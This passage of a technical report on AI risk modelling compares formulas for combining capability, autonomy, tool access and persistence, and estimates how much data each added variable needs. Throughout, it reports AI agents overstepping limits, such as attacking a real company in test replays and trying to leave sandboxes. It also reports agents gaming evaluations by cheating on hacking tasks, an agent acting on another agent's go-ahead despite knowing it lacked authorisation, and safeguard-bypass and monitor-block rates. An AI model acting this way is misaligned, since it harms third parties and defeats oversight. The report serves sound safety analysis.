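The benefit of a longer run also depends on the kind of task. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. Persistence would then matter much more on a hacking pathway than on one where a person acts on bad medical advice.

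A token budget is an imperfect measure of persistence because the tester can spend it on one long attempt or several short ones, and only the long attempt resembles an agent that keeps running. The Last Ones also has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a watched network, defenders would have more time to notice a longer run, so the gain from running longer could be smaller.

These experiments also measure capability (success at tasks) rather than harm. A modeller who takes a horizon measured with a budget of 50 million tokens and then raises the risk for a long-running deployment would count the same effect twice. Recording the token budget beside each horizon would prevent this.

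### Instructions and approval

Deployment settings other than running time can also change a fixed model's results. After its incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of exercise. The rate can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with the software and standing instructions of the released ChatGPT. OpenAI changed the software and the instructions together, so this controlled comparison does not show how much each contributed.

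Anthropic separated some of these influences for Opus 4.7. It took the transcript up to the point where the model had found the real company, inserted different pieces of information, and had the model continue from there many times.

| Information added | Any action against the real company | Actions beyond reading, such as changing data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% | 17% |
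| A notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A firm note from the operator that access is prohibited | 0% | 0% |

The model's skill, tools and network connection were the same in every row. Evidence that the company was real had almost no effect on attacks, while statements that the attack was unauthorised greatly reduced them. None of the four variables covers such statements. The agent could still reach the company after the operator's note, so its affordances had not changed.

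Other models reacted differently to added information. Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when Anthropic gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. Weaker evidence made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it usually continued the attack.

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, compared instructions across many more models. He gave 22 models the same 23 hacking tasks with three prompts: one with no rule against cheating, one that told the model to solve the task legitimately, and one that listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure. He audited all 1,518 runs. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but in four models a prompt increased it. With only 23 tasks per model and prompt, some of those increases may be due to chance.

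Under the stricter prompts, the cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure. If a company removes one of an agent's tools, the agent may likewise turn to another route. The modeller then cannot estimate the remaining harm by subtracting only the harm that came through the removed tool.

The evidence on approval is less direct. Anthropic checked how Claude Code's auto mode would have handled the agents' actions in three of its incidents. Auto mode examines proposed actions, blocks dangerous ones, and asks the user after three blocks in a row. It would have blocked 66% of the actions by Mythos 5 and 55% of those by Opus 4.7, but only 7% of those by an unreleased research model. Anthropic suspects that the research model's work looked too much like an ordinary exercise.

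In a small number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company after a block, whereas Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. The value of the same supervision therefore depends on the model, but these replays tested an automatic reviewer, not a person.

Two events show how much the quality of approval can matter. In AISI's test, the maintainer of the open-source project refused the malicious code. In OpenAI's incident, an agent paused because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted a message telling it to go. On Feng and colleagues' scale, which allows the user to be another AI agent, that message would count as approval.

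### Propensity as a further variable

Propensity varies widely between models in the same test. Anthropic tested eight of its models in two kinds of simulated scenario. In one, the model could complete a hacking exercise only by going outside the exercise's limits, and Anthropic counted the runs in which it took a severely harmful action, such as breaking into another organisation's system. In the other, the model could finish an ordinary programming task only by probing the boundary of its sandbox, the sealed environment it was working in.

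| Claude model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempts to leave the sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Capability does not explain these differences. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as the most capable model it compared, yet the model's rate of severe harm was less than half that of Mythos 5, and it never tried to leave the sandbox.

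The table also casts doubt on treating propensity as a single number. The rank correlation between its two columns is zero, so a model's rank on one test doesn't help predict its rank on the other. Eight models are too few to settle the question, but modellers would be wise to measure propensity separately for each pathway.

Another Anthropic experiment comes closer to varying propensity alone. Anthropic simulated parts of the Hugging Face attack, using simple exploits so that skill would matter little. The eight ordinary models never carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to be more willing to cheat did so in 38% of runs.

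The absolute rates are less reliable. Anthropic used an automated tester that tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. In the hacking exercise, the models did severe harm only when their written reasoning treated the situation as fake in some way, which it was. Anthropic therefore warns against assuming that the rates apply to real deployments.

Anthropic also tested its models for biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, Mythos 5 averaged about 4 and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6.

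Rates of misbehaviour also vary widely between developers. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, so rates can also differ widely between models from one company.

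AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it tested on hacking tasks sometimes tried to cheat, and that the rate showed no clear trend with capability. AISI attributes the differences between models largely to how developers train them. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 9.1% for Opus 4.7 to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, based on 475 runs of each model.

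The models differed more in AISI's internet incident. Mythos 5 acted against real people or organisations in 9 of its 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, while the other five models did so in none of their 44. This is better evidence than a single incident because all the models had internet access and worked on the same pair of simulated networks. But it was not a controlled experiment. Some prompts wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution, and the runs were not independent because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

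### How far capability can stand in for the rest

Capability might still be the best single measure if the other variables rise with it. Anthropic's records of Claude Code give this some support, since the longest runs almost doubled in length within three months as newer models came out. The Hugging Face incident is stronger support. If a capable agent can obtain its own network access, a list of the access its owner granted is less informative, and capability may matter more than anything on it.

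However, companies can weaken the link between capability and access, and the incidents have given them reason to. AISI now requires its testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. OpenAI is moving risky work into more isolated environments. Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers of AI agents at IBM for *The Perils of Agency* and found that the developers often controlled risk by limiting the agents' autonomy or the complexity of their goals. If companies restrict their most dangerous models the most, access could fall as capability rises.

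The interviews record the views of developers at one company, not measured harm, and Lee and colleagues found that the developers lacked reliable ways to check whether their limits worked. But the interviews show that people adjust the deployment to the AI model. When the variables are correlated because of such decisions, their separate effects are hard to estimate, and a hazard model based only on capability can become inaccurate as soon as the decisions change.

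Misuse better supports using a short list of variables. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven areas of harm, including scams, surveillance and influence operations. A fraudster who has a chatbot draft messages, then sends them by hand, supplies the intent and the tools, so the fraud can be just as harmful when the model has almost no autonomy.

Gray Swan's tests for chemical and biological misuse likewise need only a conversation. Gray Swan estimates the chance that one attempt to get help with a weapon will get past a model's safeguards. The chance for chemical weapons was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. These models need no tools or long runs to pose a risk, but their safeguards differ, so capability alone would not be enough to measure the hazard on this pathway either.

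A model can also be a large or a small hazard depending on who can use it. Anterola and colleagues model the yearly harm from AI-assisted cybercrime as dependent on capability and release conditions, which range from free downloads to access for vetted customers only. For a model as capable as Mythos Preview, they calculate that the added harm would stay below 1 billion dollars a year only if effective access fell to about 1.5% of what a public release would give. They chose many of the inputs themselves, so the percentage is illustrative.

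Persistence also matters when a criminal directs an agent to carry out an attack instead of asking for advice. The criminal supplies the intent, but the agent still needs enough tokens to finish a long sequence of steps. AISI expects more people to be able to afford long runs as token prices fall, which would increase the danger even from models already on the market.

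## Formulas for combining the variables

To estimate how much harm a particular agent will do, the modeller needs a damage surface, which gives a probability of harm for every combination of capability, autonomy, affordances and persistence. Most combinations have no record of harm, so the modeller cannot estimate each one separately and has to use a formula to supply the missing values. The shape of the formula then determines how much a single safeguard lowers the estimate, and which of two systems looks more dangerous.

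Sienicki and Sienicki discuss several candidate formulas as illustrations and have calibrated none of them. They use scores from 0 to 1 only for convenience, and warn that a shared range doesn't make the variables interchangeable or determine their weights. After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that there was no consensus on which model structure suits which class of AI risk.

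### Four rules applied to two systems

Suppose an analyst scores two systems from 0 to 1 on each variable. System P scores 0.9 for capability, autonomy and persistence but only 0.1 for affordances. It could be a strong agent that works unsupervised for weeks in a sealed environment. System Q scores 0.7 on all four variables. The table applies four rules to these invented scores, with two versions of the logistic curve.

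| Rule | Formula | System P | System Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | $\tfrac14\sum_i z_i$ | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Product | $\prod_i z_i$ | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Minimum | $\min_i z_i$ | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Logistic curve without interactions | $\sigma(-6+2\sum_i z_i)$ | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Logistic curve with interactions | $\sigma(-6+\sum_i z_i+\sum_{i<j} z_i z_j)$ | 0.38 | 0.44 |

Here $z_i$ is the score on variable $i$, and $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

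A weighted sum assumes that each variable's contribution to the danger doesn't depend on the others, so P's three high scores make up for its lack of access. A product assumes that each variable scales the effect of the others, so one low score lowers the whole result. A minimum assumes that the lowest-scoring variable limits the harm. The logistic curve ranks systems in the same order as a weighted sum unless the modeller adds interaction terms, which here put Q slightly ahead.

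Averaging can also make a safeguard look less effective than the other rules do. Suppose Q's owner takes away a database password, which cuts Q's affordances score from 0.7 to 0.1. The average falls from 0.70 to 0.55, or by 21%. The product falls from 0.24 to 0.03 and the minimum from 0.70 to 0.10, a drop of 86% in both cases.

### Weighted sums in published scoring schemes

Weighted scores are common in schemes for rating AI agents, partly because they are easy to explain. *AURA* (2025), for example, scores an agent's action on several dimensions, weights the scores and combines them into a single normalised number.

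Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, show how adding points for tools can distort a score. They designed a score for AI agents at financial institutions and tried it on 17 invented agents. The simplest version multiplies an agent's potential impact (1 to 10) by its autonomy (1 to 5), then adds points for each tool. An agent that only indexes logs and documents, with an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1, scores 2 + 30 = 32 because it has 60 read-only tools at half a point each. An agent that values collateral scores 29, although its impact is 7 and its autonomy is 3.

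To fix this, Narayanan and Nagaraj cap the tool points at 20 and give them a weight of 0.4, with 0.6 for impact times autonomy. The indexing agent then scores 9.2, which is in the lowest of three risk tiers. Tools can add at most 8 points and the middle tier starts at 15.2, so no number of tools can lift a harmless agent out of the lowest tier.

Because of the cap, four tools that each make irreversible wire transfers earn 20 points, the same as the 60 read-only ones. The impact score is meant to capture that difference, but the formula multiplies impact by autonomy. An agent with an impact of 9 scores at most 13.4, which is in the lowest tier, if a person approves every action, and can score 35 if nobody reviews its actions. This large reduction for supervision is reasonable only if the person approving the actions checks them carefully.

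Another remedy is to let the highest scores override the average. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) places a typical tool-using agent in the high-risk tier, although its average score is only 2.08, because it scores 3 on two dimensions, its reach into other systems and the routes by which data can leak out. This is close to taking the maximum, which would give P 0.9 and Q 0.7, reversing the order that the minimum gives. A maximum makes sense if one high variable is enough to cause harm, but high capability is not enough without a route to the outside world.

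### Products and minimums

Sienicki and Sienicki object that multiplying all the variables makes the score zero whenever any one of them is zero. An agent that erases a company's backups with a single command could score zero for persistence. A system without tools can still do harm through people who act on what it writes. They would accept multiplication only if it were justified for the specific pathway.

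A modeller can avoid zeros by starting each scale at 1, as Narayanan and Nagaraj do, but the choice of scale then affects the result. On their scale from 1 to 5, a fully supervised agent counts as one-fifth as dangerous as an unsupervised one with the same impact. On a scale from 1 to 10, it would count as one-tenth as dangerous. Low scores also need more care in a product than in a sum. If a second assessor scored P's affordances at 0.4 instead of 0.1, P's product would rise from 0.07 to 0.29 and exceed Q's.

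Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps gives the exact chance that all of them succeed, provided each probability is calculated assuming the earlier steps succeeded. A risk model of a cyber-attack might multiply the chance that an AI model writes working malware by the chance that this malware then evades detection. Modellers often ignore the condition that earlier steps succeeded and treat the steps as independent. Jackson and colleagues consider this rarely justified, because an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose half of all AI models can do both steps and the other half can do neither. Each step has a 0.5 chance, so multiplying gives 0.25, but a randomly chosen model has a 0.5 chance of completing the attack.

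The evidence on cyber-attacks fits a product better than a minimum. On the simulated network attack, AISI found that success required both a strong model and a large token budget, which is consistent with either formula. The formulas differ when the budget is small, because a better model would still help under a product but not under a strict minimum, where the budget would remain the limit. In AISI's time-horizon tests, the current best models' horizons were about three times as long as another recent model's on the small budget and about three and a half times as long on the large one. This ratio is roughly constant, as it would be under a product. However, these horizons measure success at tasks, and harm might follow a different formula.

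### Interactions inside a logistic curve

The most flexible formula that Sienicki and Sienicki give is a logistic curve with interaction terms. For two variables it is

$$\rho_k=\sigma(b_0+b_1z_1+b_2z_2+b_{12}z_1z_2)$$

Here $\rho_k$ is the score for pathway $k$, $b_0$ sets the level when both variables are zero, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the effects of the two variables, and $b_{12}$ is the interaction between them. With all four variables, the curve has $b_0$ plus a term for each variable and each pair, so there are 11 coefficients to fit. Sienicki and Sienicki do not treat the score as a probability, but a modeller with data could fit the same curve to the probability of harm.

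When harm is rare, $\sigma(u)$ is close to $e^u$, so raising any variable by a fixed amount multiplies the probability by a roughly constant factor, even without interaction terms. If a variable's coefficient is 2, for example, raising its score by 0.5 makes harm about 2.7 times as likely. The formula therefore behaves much like a product of the variables, except that a variable scored zero multiplies the result by 1 instead of making it zero.

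The logistic curve also never reaches zero. In *Vector-valued fragility functions for seismic risk evaluation*, Gehl, Seyedi and Douglas (2013) fitted damage surfaces to 777 computer simulations of earthquakes shaking a two-storey masonry building, and the logistic curve gave some chance of damage even with no shaking. They therefore preferred a curve based on a weighted sum of the logarithms of two intensity measures. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the measures, each raised to a power, so the probability of damage falls to zero if either measure does. That is right for a building when the ground is still, but for AI it would bring back the problem with an agent that scores zero for persistence.

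In a logistic curve, a positive interaction term $b_{12}$ does not guarantee a positive interaction in the probability. Suppose a strong model and broad access each add 2 to the curve's input, and having both adds another 0.5. The other terms add up to −5 with good safeguards and −1 with poor ones. The table gives the probability of harm.

| Safeguards | Weak model, narrow access | Weak model, broad access | Strong model, narrow access | Strong model, broad access |
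| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 0.007 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.378 |
| Poor | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.971 |

With good safeguards, broad access adds 0.04 to the probability for the weak model and 0.33 for the strong one, so capability and access reinforce each other. With poor safeguards, it adds 0.46 for the weak model and 0.24 for the strong one. The interaction coefficient is 0.5 in both rows, but with poor safeguards the strong model is already likely to cause harm with narrow access. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, broad access can add less.

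The general formula is in Norton, Wang and Ai, in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*. If $F$ is the probability of harm, the interaction between two continuous variables is

$$\frac{\partial^2F}{\partial z_1\partial z_2}=b_{12}F(1-F)+(b_1+b_{12}z_2)(b_2+b_{12}z_1)\,F(1-F)(1-2F)$$

The first term has the sign of $b_{12}$. If each variable raises the probability, the second term is positive when $F$ is below one-half and negative when it is above, so it can outweigh a positive first term when harm is already likely. The second term remains when $b_{12}$ is zero, so the variables can interact even in a model with no interaction coefficient. Norton and colleagues cite a review of 13 economics journals that found 72 articles with interaction terms in models of this kind, none of which interpreted the coefficient correctly.

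Simonsohn (2017), in *Interactions in Logit Regressions*, distinguishes "conceptual" interactions, in which the variables really influence each other, from "mechanical" ones, which come only from the shape of the logit curve. He recommends using the interaction coefficient to study how the variables are related, and the change in probability to answer practical questions about outcomes, such as a catastrophe modeller's loss estimate. Catastrophes are rare, so a positive coefficient normally does mean a positive interaction in probability. The sign is more likely to reverse in tests where harm is common, such as the replays in which Claude Opus 4.7 usually acted against a real company. Two variables that weaken each other's effect in such a test may not do so at low probabilities.

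### Different variables for different pathways

Sienicki and Sienicki reject a single formula for all AI harm and give each pathway its own list of variables.

| Pathway | Hazard variables | Other variables |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unintended action by an agent | Capability, autonomy, affordances, persistence, strategic competence | Degree of misalignment, weakness of safeguards |
| Misuse | Capability, affordances | Severity of the misuse, weakness of safeguards |
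| Organisational failure | Capability, affordances | Vulnerability of the organisation, weakness of safeguards |
| Competitive deployment | Capability, affordances | Competitive pressure, weakness of safeguards |

Autonomy and persistence are missing from the misuse row because a person can plan and carry out the steps that the system cannot. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that a variable left off a list may still be relevant. Persistence matters when a criminal sends an agent to carry out a long attack, so treating advice to criminals and attacks by agents as separate pathways would be more accurate.

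The ranking of systems P and Q reverses between pathways, so no single set of weights would give both orders. Someone who wants advice on an attack can copy P's answers out by hand, so its lack of tools is hardly an obstacle. Capability matters most on that pathway, and P is the greater hazard, at 0.9 against Q's 0.7. For unintended action, both the product and the minimum rank Q higher, because P can reach almost nothing.

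Models of physical damage also need different variables for different outcomes. Three variables helped Massarra and colleagues predict the complete failure of homes, but only wave height helped them predict partial damage. Gehl and colleagues had to weight their two measures differently for a building that yields and one that collapses, so they avoided describing the combination as a single hybrid measure.

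*Fragility Analysis of High-Rise RC Frame* (Xu and Wen, 2020) also found that the best second variable depends on how much sway is being predicted. The study simulated an 11-storey concrete building with a natural period of 1.6 seconds. For slight sway, the most useful addition was the strength of shaking at a period of about 0.5 seconds, near the building's second natural period. For larger sway, it was the strength at 2.4 seconds, because a damaged building sways more slowly.

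A modeller with several pathways still has to combine them. Sienicki and Sienicki leave the function for doing this unspecified because the pathways overlap. For example, competition may weaken the safeguards against misuse. Overlap has a limited effect on the chance that at least one of two rare harms occurs. If misuse has a 0.10 chance of causing a serious loss in a year and unintended action a 0.05 chance, the chance of at least one such loss is between 0.10 and 0.15, however the two are related. Overlap has a greater effect on the chance of both in the same year, which can be anything from 0 to 0.05.

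Jackson and colleagues expect the field to need several models because different decisions need different designs. A regulator checking whether a system has crossed a risk threshold needs a model that is clear near that threshold. A company choosing between safeguards needs a model that accurately represents how each one prevents harm.

### A threshold becomes a surface

With one variable, a threshold is a number, such as a wind speed of 96 mph. With two variables, it is a curve through all the combinations that have the same probability of harm. With four, it is a surface that separates acceptable combinations from unacceptable ones.

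The shape of the threshold curve depends on the rule for combining the variables. If only capability and affordances count, and the threshold passes through the point where both are 0.7, a system with a capability of 1.0 reaches the threshold at an affordance score of 0.40 under the average, 0.49 under the product and 0.70 under the minimum. A developer that used the average would restrict its strongest model's access at a much lower affordance score than one that used the minimum.

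Xu and Wen show how engineers can locate such a boundary by experiment. They scaled up each of 40 earthquake recordings until the building's sideways drift reached 1% of the storey height, and noted the spectral acceleration required. They then fitted a line relating that acceleration to the second variable, the ratio of the shaking at a longer period to the shaking at the building's own period. The required acceleration fell as the ratio rose. The line marks the boundary between shaking that typically causes this much drift and shaking that does not. An AI tester could do the same by increasing the token budget of several models until each completed an attack, then plotting the required budget against capability.

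Most current thresholds for AI don't account for this dependence. Jackson and colleagues describe the thresholds in developers' safety frameworks as largely qualitative or based on capability. A capability threshold of 0.8 would flag P but not Q on every pathway, including those where Q is more dangerous.

When a threshold depends on several variables, some pairs of systems can't be clearly ranked by intensity. One system is clearly more intense than another only if it scores at least as high on every variable and higher on at least one. P and Q can't be ranked this way, and neither can the software company's test and live agents. If the four variables were unrelated and there were no ties, only one in eight random pairs of systems could be ranked this way. The proportion is higher if the variables tend to rise together.

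A system that scores higher on every variable is more dangerous only if danger increases with each variable. Sienicki and Sienicki deliberately do not assume this. For example, a more capable agent may make fewer mistakes, so capability could lower the risk of accidental deletions.

Calculating the expected loss does not require a ranking, because the sum uses only each combination's yearly rate and probability of harm. Analysts can rank systems afterwards by estimated loss, but that ranking applies only to the pathways and exposure in the calculation. For example, two companies with different backups could rank the same two agents differently.

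A formula also gives a value for combinations that nobody has observed. Two of the intensity measures in Gehl and colleagues' simulations had a correlation of 0.81, so few cases were high on one and low on the other. Gehl and colleagues therefore marked a band around the usual relationship between the two measures and treated the surface as valid only inside it. Massarra, Friedland and colleagues (2020) warn against applying their hurricane model to events stronger than those in the area they derived it from.

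The four rules disagree most about lopsided systems such as P. If the variables usually rise together, such systems will be missing from the data, and a sum, a product and a minimum may fit records of ordinary use almost equally well. To find out which rule is right, testers would have to create lopsided cases, for example by giving a weak model broad access in a realistic simulation, or a strong model very little.

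## How much data each added variable needs

A modeller who uses capability, autonomy, affordances and persistence together has to estimate both the joint distribution of the four variables among deployed agents and the probability of harm at each combination. Usage records can help estimate the distribution. Incident reports help less with the probability of harm because, as Jackson and colleagues observe, they often lack detail on the tools and capabilities involved. A modeller cannot assign an incident without those details to a combination, so most of the evidence on harm has to come from tests.

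### Counting what must be fitted

The most direct method divides each variable into levels and estimates every combination, or cell, separately. Four variables with five levels each make 625 cells. Fitting a logistic curve instead requires estimating only a few coefficients.

| Variables | Cells, with five levels each | Coefficients without interactions | Coefficients with all pairwise interactions |
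| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 25 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 125 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 625 | 5 | 11 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 6 | 16 |

Each cell needs more runs when harm is rare. The relative error in a small estimated probability is about $1/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of harmful runs observed, so ten harmful runs give an error of about a third. If 1% of runs end in harm, testers need about 1,000 runs per cell to observe ten. With five levels per variable, that makes 5,000 runs for one variable and 625,000 for four. For comparison, AISI did 122 runs of the hacking challenge in which agents acted against real people.

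A tester could estimate all 11 coefficients of the four-variable curve from only the 16 cells in which every variable is at its lowest or highest level. At 1,000 runs per cell, that takes 16,000 runs. This works only if the log-odds of harm change linearly between each variable's lowest and highest levels, and if no three variables have a joint effect beyond their pairwise ones. Testing only the extremes can't show whether the change is linear. It may well be nonlinear, since Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI agents than tasks that take 2 minutes.

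Interactions take more data to estimate than single effects. Suppose testers divide their runs equally among four combinations: a weak or a strong model, with narrow or broad access. The effect of access is the difference between two averages, each taken over half the runs. The interaction is the difference between the access effects for the strong and weak models, so it compares four averages, each taken over a quarter of the runs. The variance of the estimate is four times as large, so the same precision takes four times as many runs. If the interaction is also half the size of the access effect, the same relative precision takes 16 times as many.

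Baker shows the same trade-off with real simulations and only one variable. He shook his model of the Van Nuys building with 40 recordings at each of 10 levels of spectral acceleration, 400 simulations in all. He also fitted a straight line, on logarithmic scales, to the results of 60 recordings. The line needs only three numbers: an intercept, a slope and a measure of scatter. Up to about 1 g (the acceleration of gravity), the two methods gave similar average drifts. In stronger shaking, the drifts rose faster than the line and became more scattered. None of the 60 recordings made the building collapse, so the second method gave no information about collapse, the outcome that matters most. Baker ran 400 simulations for research purposes and says an engineer could manage with far fewer.

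The amount of data needed to add epsilon depended heavily on the method. The straight line needed one more coefficient. Regression at each level needed two more per level, or 20 in total, and Baker fitted them to the same 400 simulations. Sorting the recordings into bins by epsilon needs much more data. With five bins, the 40 recordings at a level average 8 per bin. A second extra variable would reduce that to 1.6 and a third to 0.3, but Baker's reweighting method needs at least one recording in every bin. He considers bins practical for two variables at most.

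The joint distribution has the same 625 cells. Their shares add up to one, so a modeller who estimates each separately needs 624 numbers. A modeller can instead estimate each variable's own distribution, which takes four numbers for five levels, and one correlation for each of the six pairs, for a total of 22 numbers. Jackson and colleagues warn that the number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 with five parameters to 45 with ten, and that modelling the dependencies can defeat its purpose by introducing new uncertain numbers. Most current AI risk models avoid the problem by assuming that all the correlations are zero.

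### How often each combination occurs in use

Data on deployed agents shows that the correlations are not zero. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from the interface that other companies use to build on its models. Its model Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Most calls were low-risk, while autonomy varied widely. For example, agents that traded cryptocurrency averaged 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, and agents that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Few groups of calls scored high on both.

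About 73% of the calls appeared to have some human involvement, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. A risk modeller would most like to know how many calls were irreversible and had no human involvement. If the two properties were independent, there would be about 2,200 such calls in the sample (27% of 0.8%), but the two percentages are consistent with any number from zero to about 8,000. Anthropic's plot of risk against autonomy does not show the actual number, because each point is an average over a group of similar calls. For privacy, Anthropic left out groups with too few calls or customers, so an unusual and dangerous combination could be missing.

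The variables are unlikely to be independent, since agents had less supervision on harder tasks. People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar link in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. One instruction from a novice typically led to about five agent actions, while one from an expert led to about 12. The agent took about eight actions per instruction when the user made most of the decisions about how to do the work, and 16 when the agent made most of the decisions about what to do.

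A common cause can also link tool access to autonomy. In interviews and a survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that decisions about permissions depend on their scope, the risk, the task and the environment. How closely people then monitor the agent depends on how risky the task feels and on their trust in the agent, time and energy. A tired engineer who trusts the agent may therefore watch it less closely while it has the database password.

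Neither of Anthropic's datasets covers all four variables. Anthropic can't reliably link the calls from other companies' agents into sessions, so it doesn't know how long those agents ran. It can follow Claude Code through a whole session, but that is one product, used mostly for programming. The study of 400,000 sessions also left out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. That use probably includes many of the agents with the most autonomy and the longest runs. Both datasets cover only Anthropic's customers, who may differ from those of other developers.

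A sample of calls overrepresents agents that make many of them. If one agent makes 1,000 calls a day and another makes 10, the first accounts for 99% of the sampled calls but only half of the deployments. The loss formula needs a yearly rate for each kind of deployment, so a modeller who treats shares of calls as shares of agents will overstate how common busy, long-running agents are.

### Why the mix changes faster than the weather

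Hurricane modellers can learn from decades of records because storm rates change slowly, but users and developers can change the mix of agent deployments within weeks. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. New users let the agent act without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. If a product had only experienced users and an equal number of newcomers joined and used it as much, the share of sessions without approval would fall from about 40% to 30%, although no existing user had changed a habit. It would rise again as the newcomers gained experience.

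The median stretch of work by Claude Code stayed between 40 and 55 seconds while the threshold for the longest 0.1% of stretches nearly doubled. That threshold then declined from mid-January, perhaps because of new users or because people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. A risk modeller studying persistence needs data on these longest stretches, but has to record 100,000 stretches to collect 100 of them.

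A large sample gives little protection against such changes. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent operating software, which includes deploying it and running live systems, grew from 14% to 21%. The share for the whole period was 17%. With 400,000 sessions, the sampling error in that figure is around a tenth of a percentage point, but it was 4 points too low for April. The share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, so the overall figure of 26% was 7 points too high for April. A modeller who wants the current mix has to discard most of the older data.

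Developers can also change the autonomy of many sessions at once. Claude Code requires users to approve each action by default, so a new default would probably affect a large share of sessions on the day of its release. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they tend to offer automated AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests, so users who tire of approving actions have few intermediate settings. Some cells of the joint distribution may be almost empty because no product offers that combination of values, and they could fill quickly once one does.

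Deployers, unlike weather, respond to risk models. If an insurer charges more for agents with broad access, some customers will narrow the access, and others may buy cover elsewhere. AISI changed its rules on internet access after its agents misused that access. Modelers therefore need to re-estimate the joint distribution of agent settings regularly.

### Variables that rise together

When two variables rise and fall together, a modeller has trouble telling which of them causes the harm. For a linear regression, the variance of an estimated coefficient shows how much trouble:

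$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat b_j)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n\,s_j^2}\cdot\frac{1}{1-R_j^2}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the scatter the model doesn't explain, $n$ is the number of cases, and $s_j^2$ is the variance of variable $j$ in the sample. $R_j^2$ is the share of that variance that the other variables predict. The last fraction is the variance inflation factor. Because $n$ is in the denominator, the modeller needs that many times as many cases to regain the lost precision. The formula is exact for linear regression and a reasonable guide for a logistic curve.

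| $R^2$ between one variable and the others | Data needed, compared with unrelated variables |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 time |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.66 | 2.9 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 0.99 | 100 times |

The third row corresponds to the simulations by Gehl and colleagues, where the two measures of shaking had a correlation of 0.81, since with two variables $R^2$ is the square of the correlation. In Maiwald and Schwarz's tsunami records, velocities were calculated from depth, so $R^2$ is in effect 1 and no amount of data is enough.

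If companies gave their most capable models the broadest access so consistently that $R^2$ reached 0.9, a modeller would need ten times as many incidents to separate the effects of capability and access as if the two were uncorrelated. Predictions for ordinary deployments, where capability and access rise together, would not need this extra data. An $R^2$ of 0.9 between the two variables means a correlation of about 0.95. The variance of the prediction for an agent one standard deviation above average on both is then proportional to $1+2/(1+0.95)$, or about 2. For an agent one standard deviation above average on capability and one below on access, it is proportional to $1+2/(1-0.95)$, or about 40. The second prediction therefore needs about 20 times as much data as the first for the same precision.

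An insurer that covers typical customers could accept this, but it is a problem for a company that wants to know how much safer its billing agent would be without the database password, because removing the password creates the unusual combination. Baker also warns that such gaps are harder to notice with more variables. His recordings included some with an epsilon between 2 and 3 and some with spectral accelerations between 0.1 and 0.3 g, but none with both. He could see this gap on a three-dimensional plot, but four intensity variables cannot be plotted that way.

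Testers can remove the correlation by choosing the combinations, for example by running every model under both narrow and broad access. $R^2$ is then zero and the factor is 1. This is impossible with records of real incidents, where customers chose the access. Tests are therefore better for estimating each variable's separate effect, even though their mix of conditions is artificial.

### When harmful cases are too few

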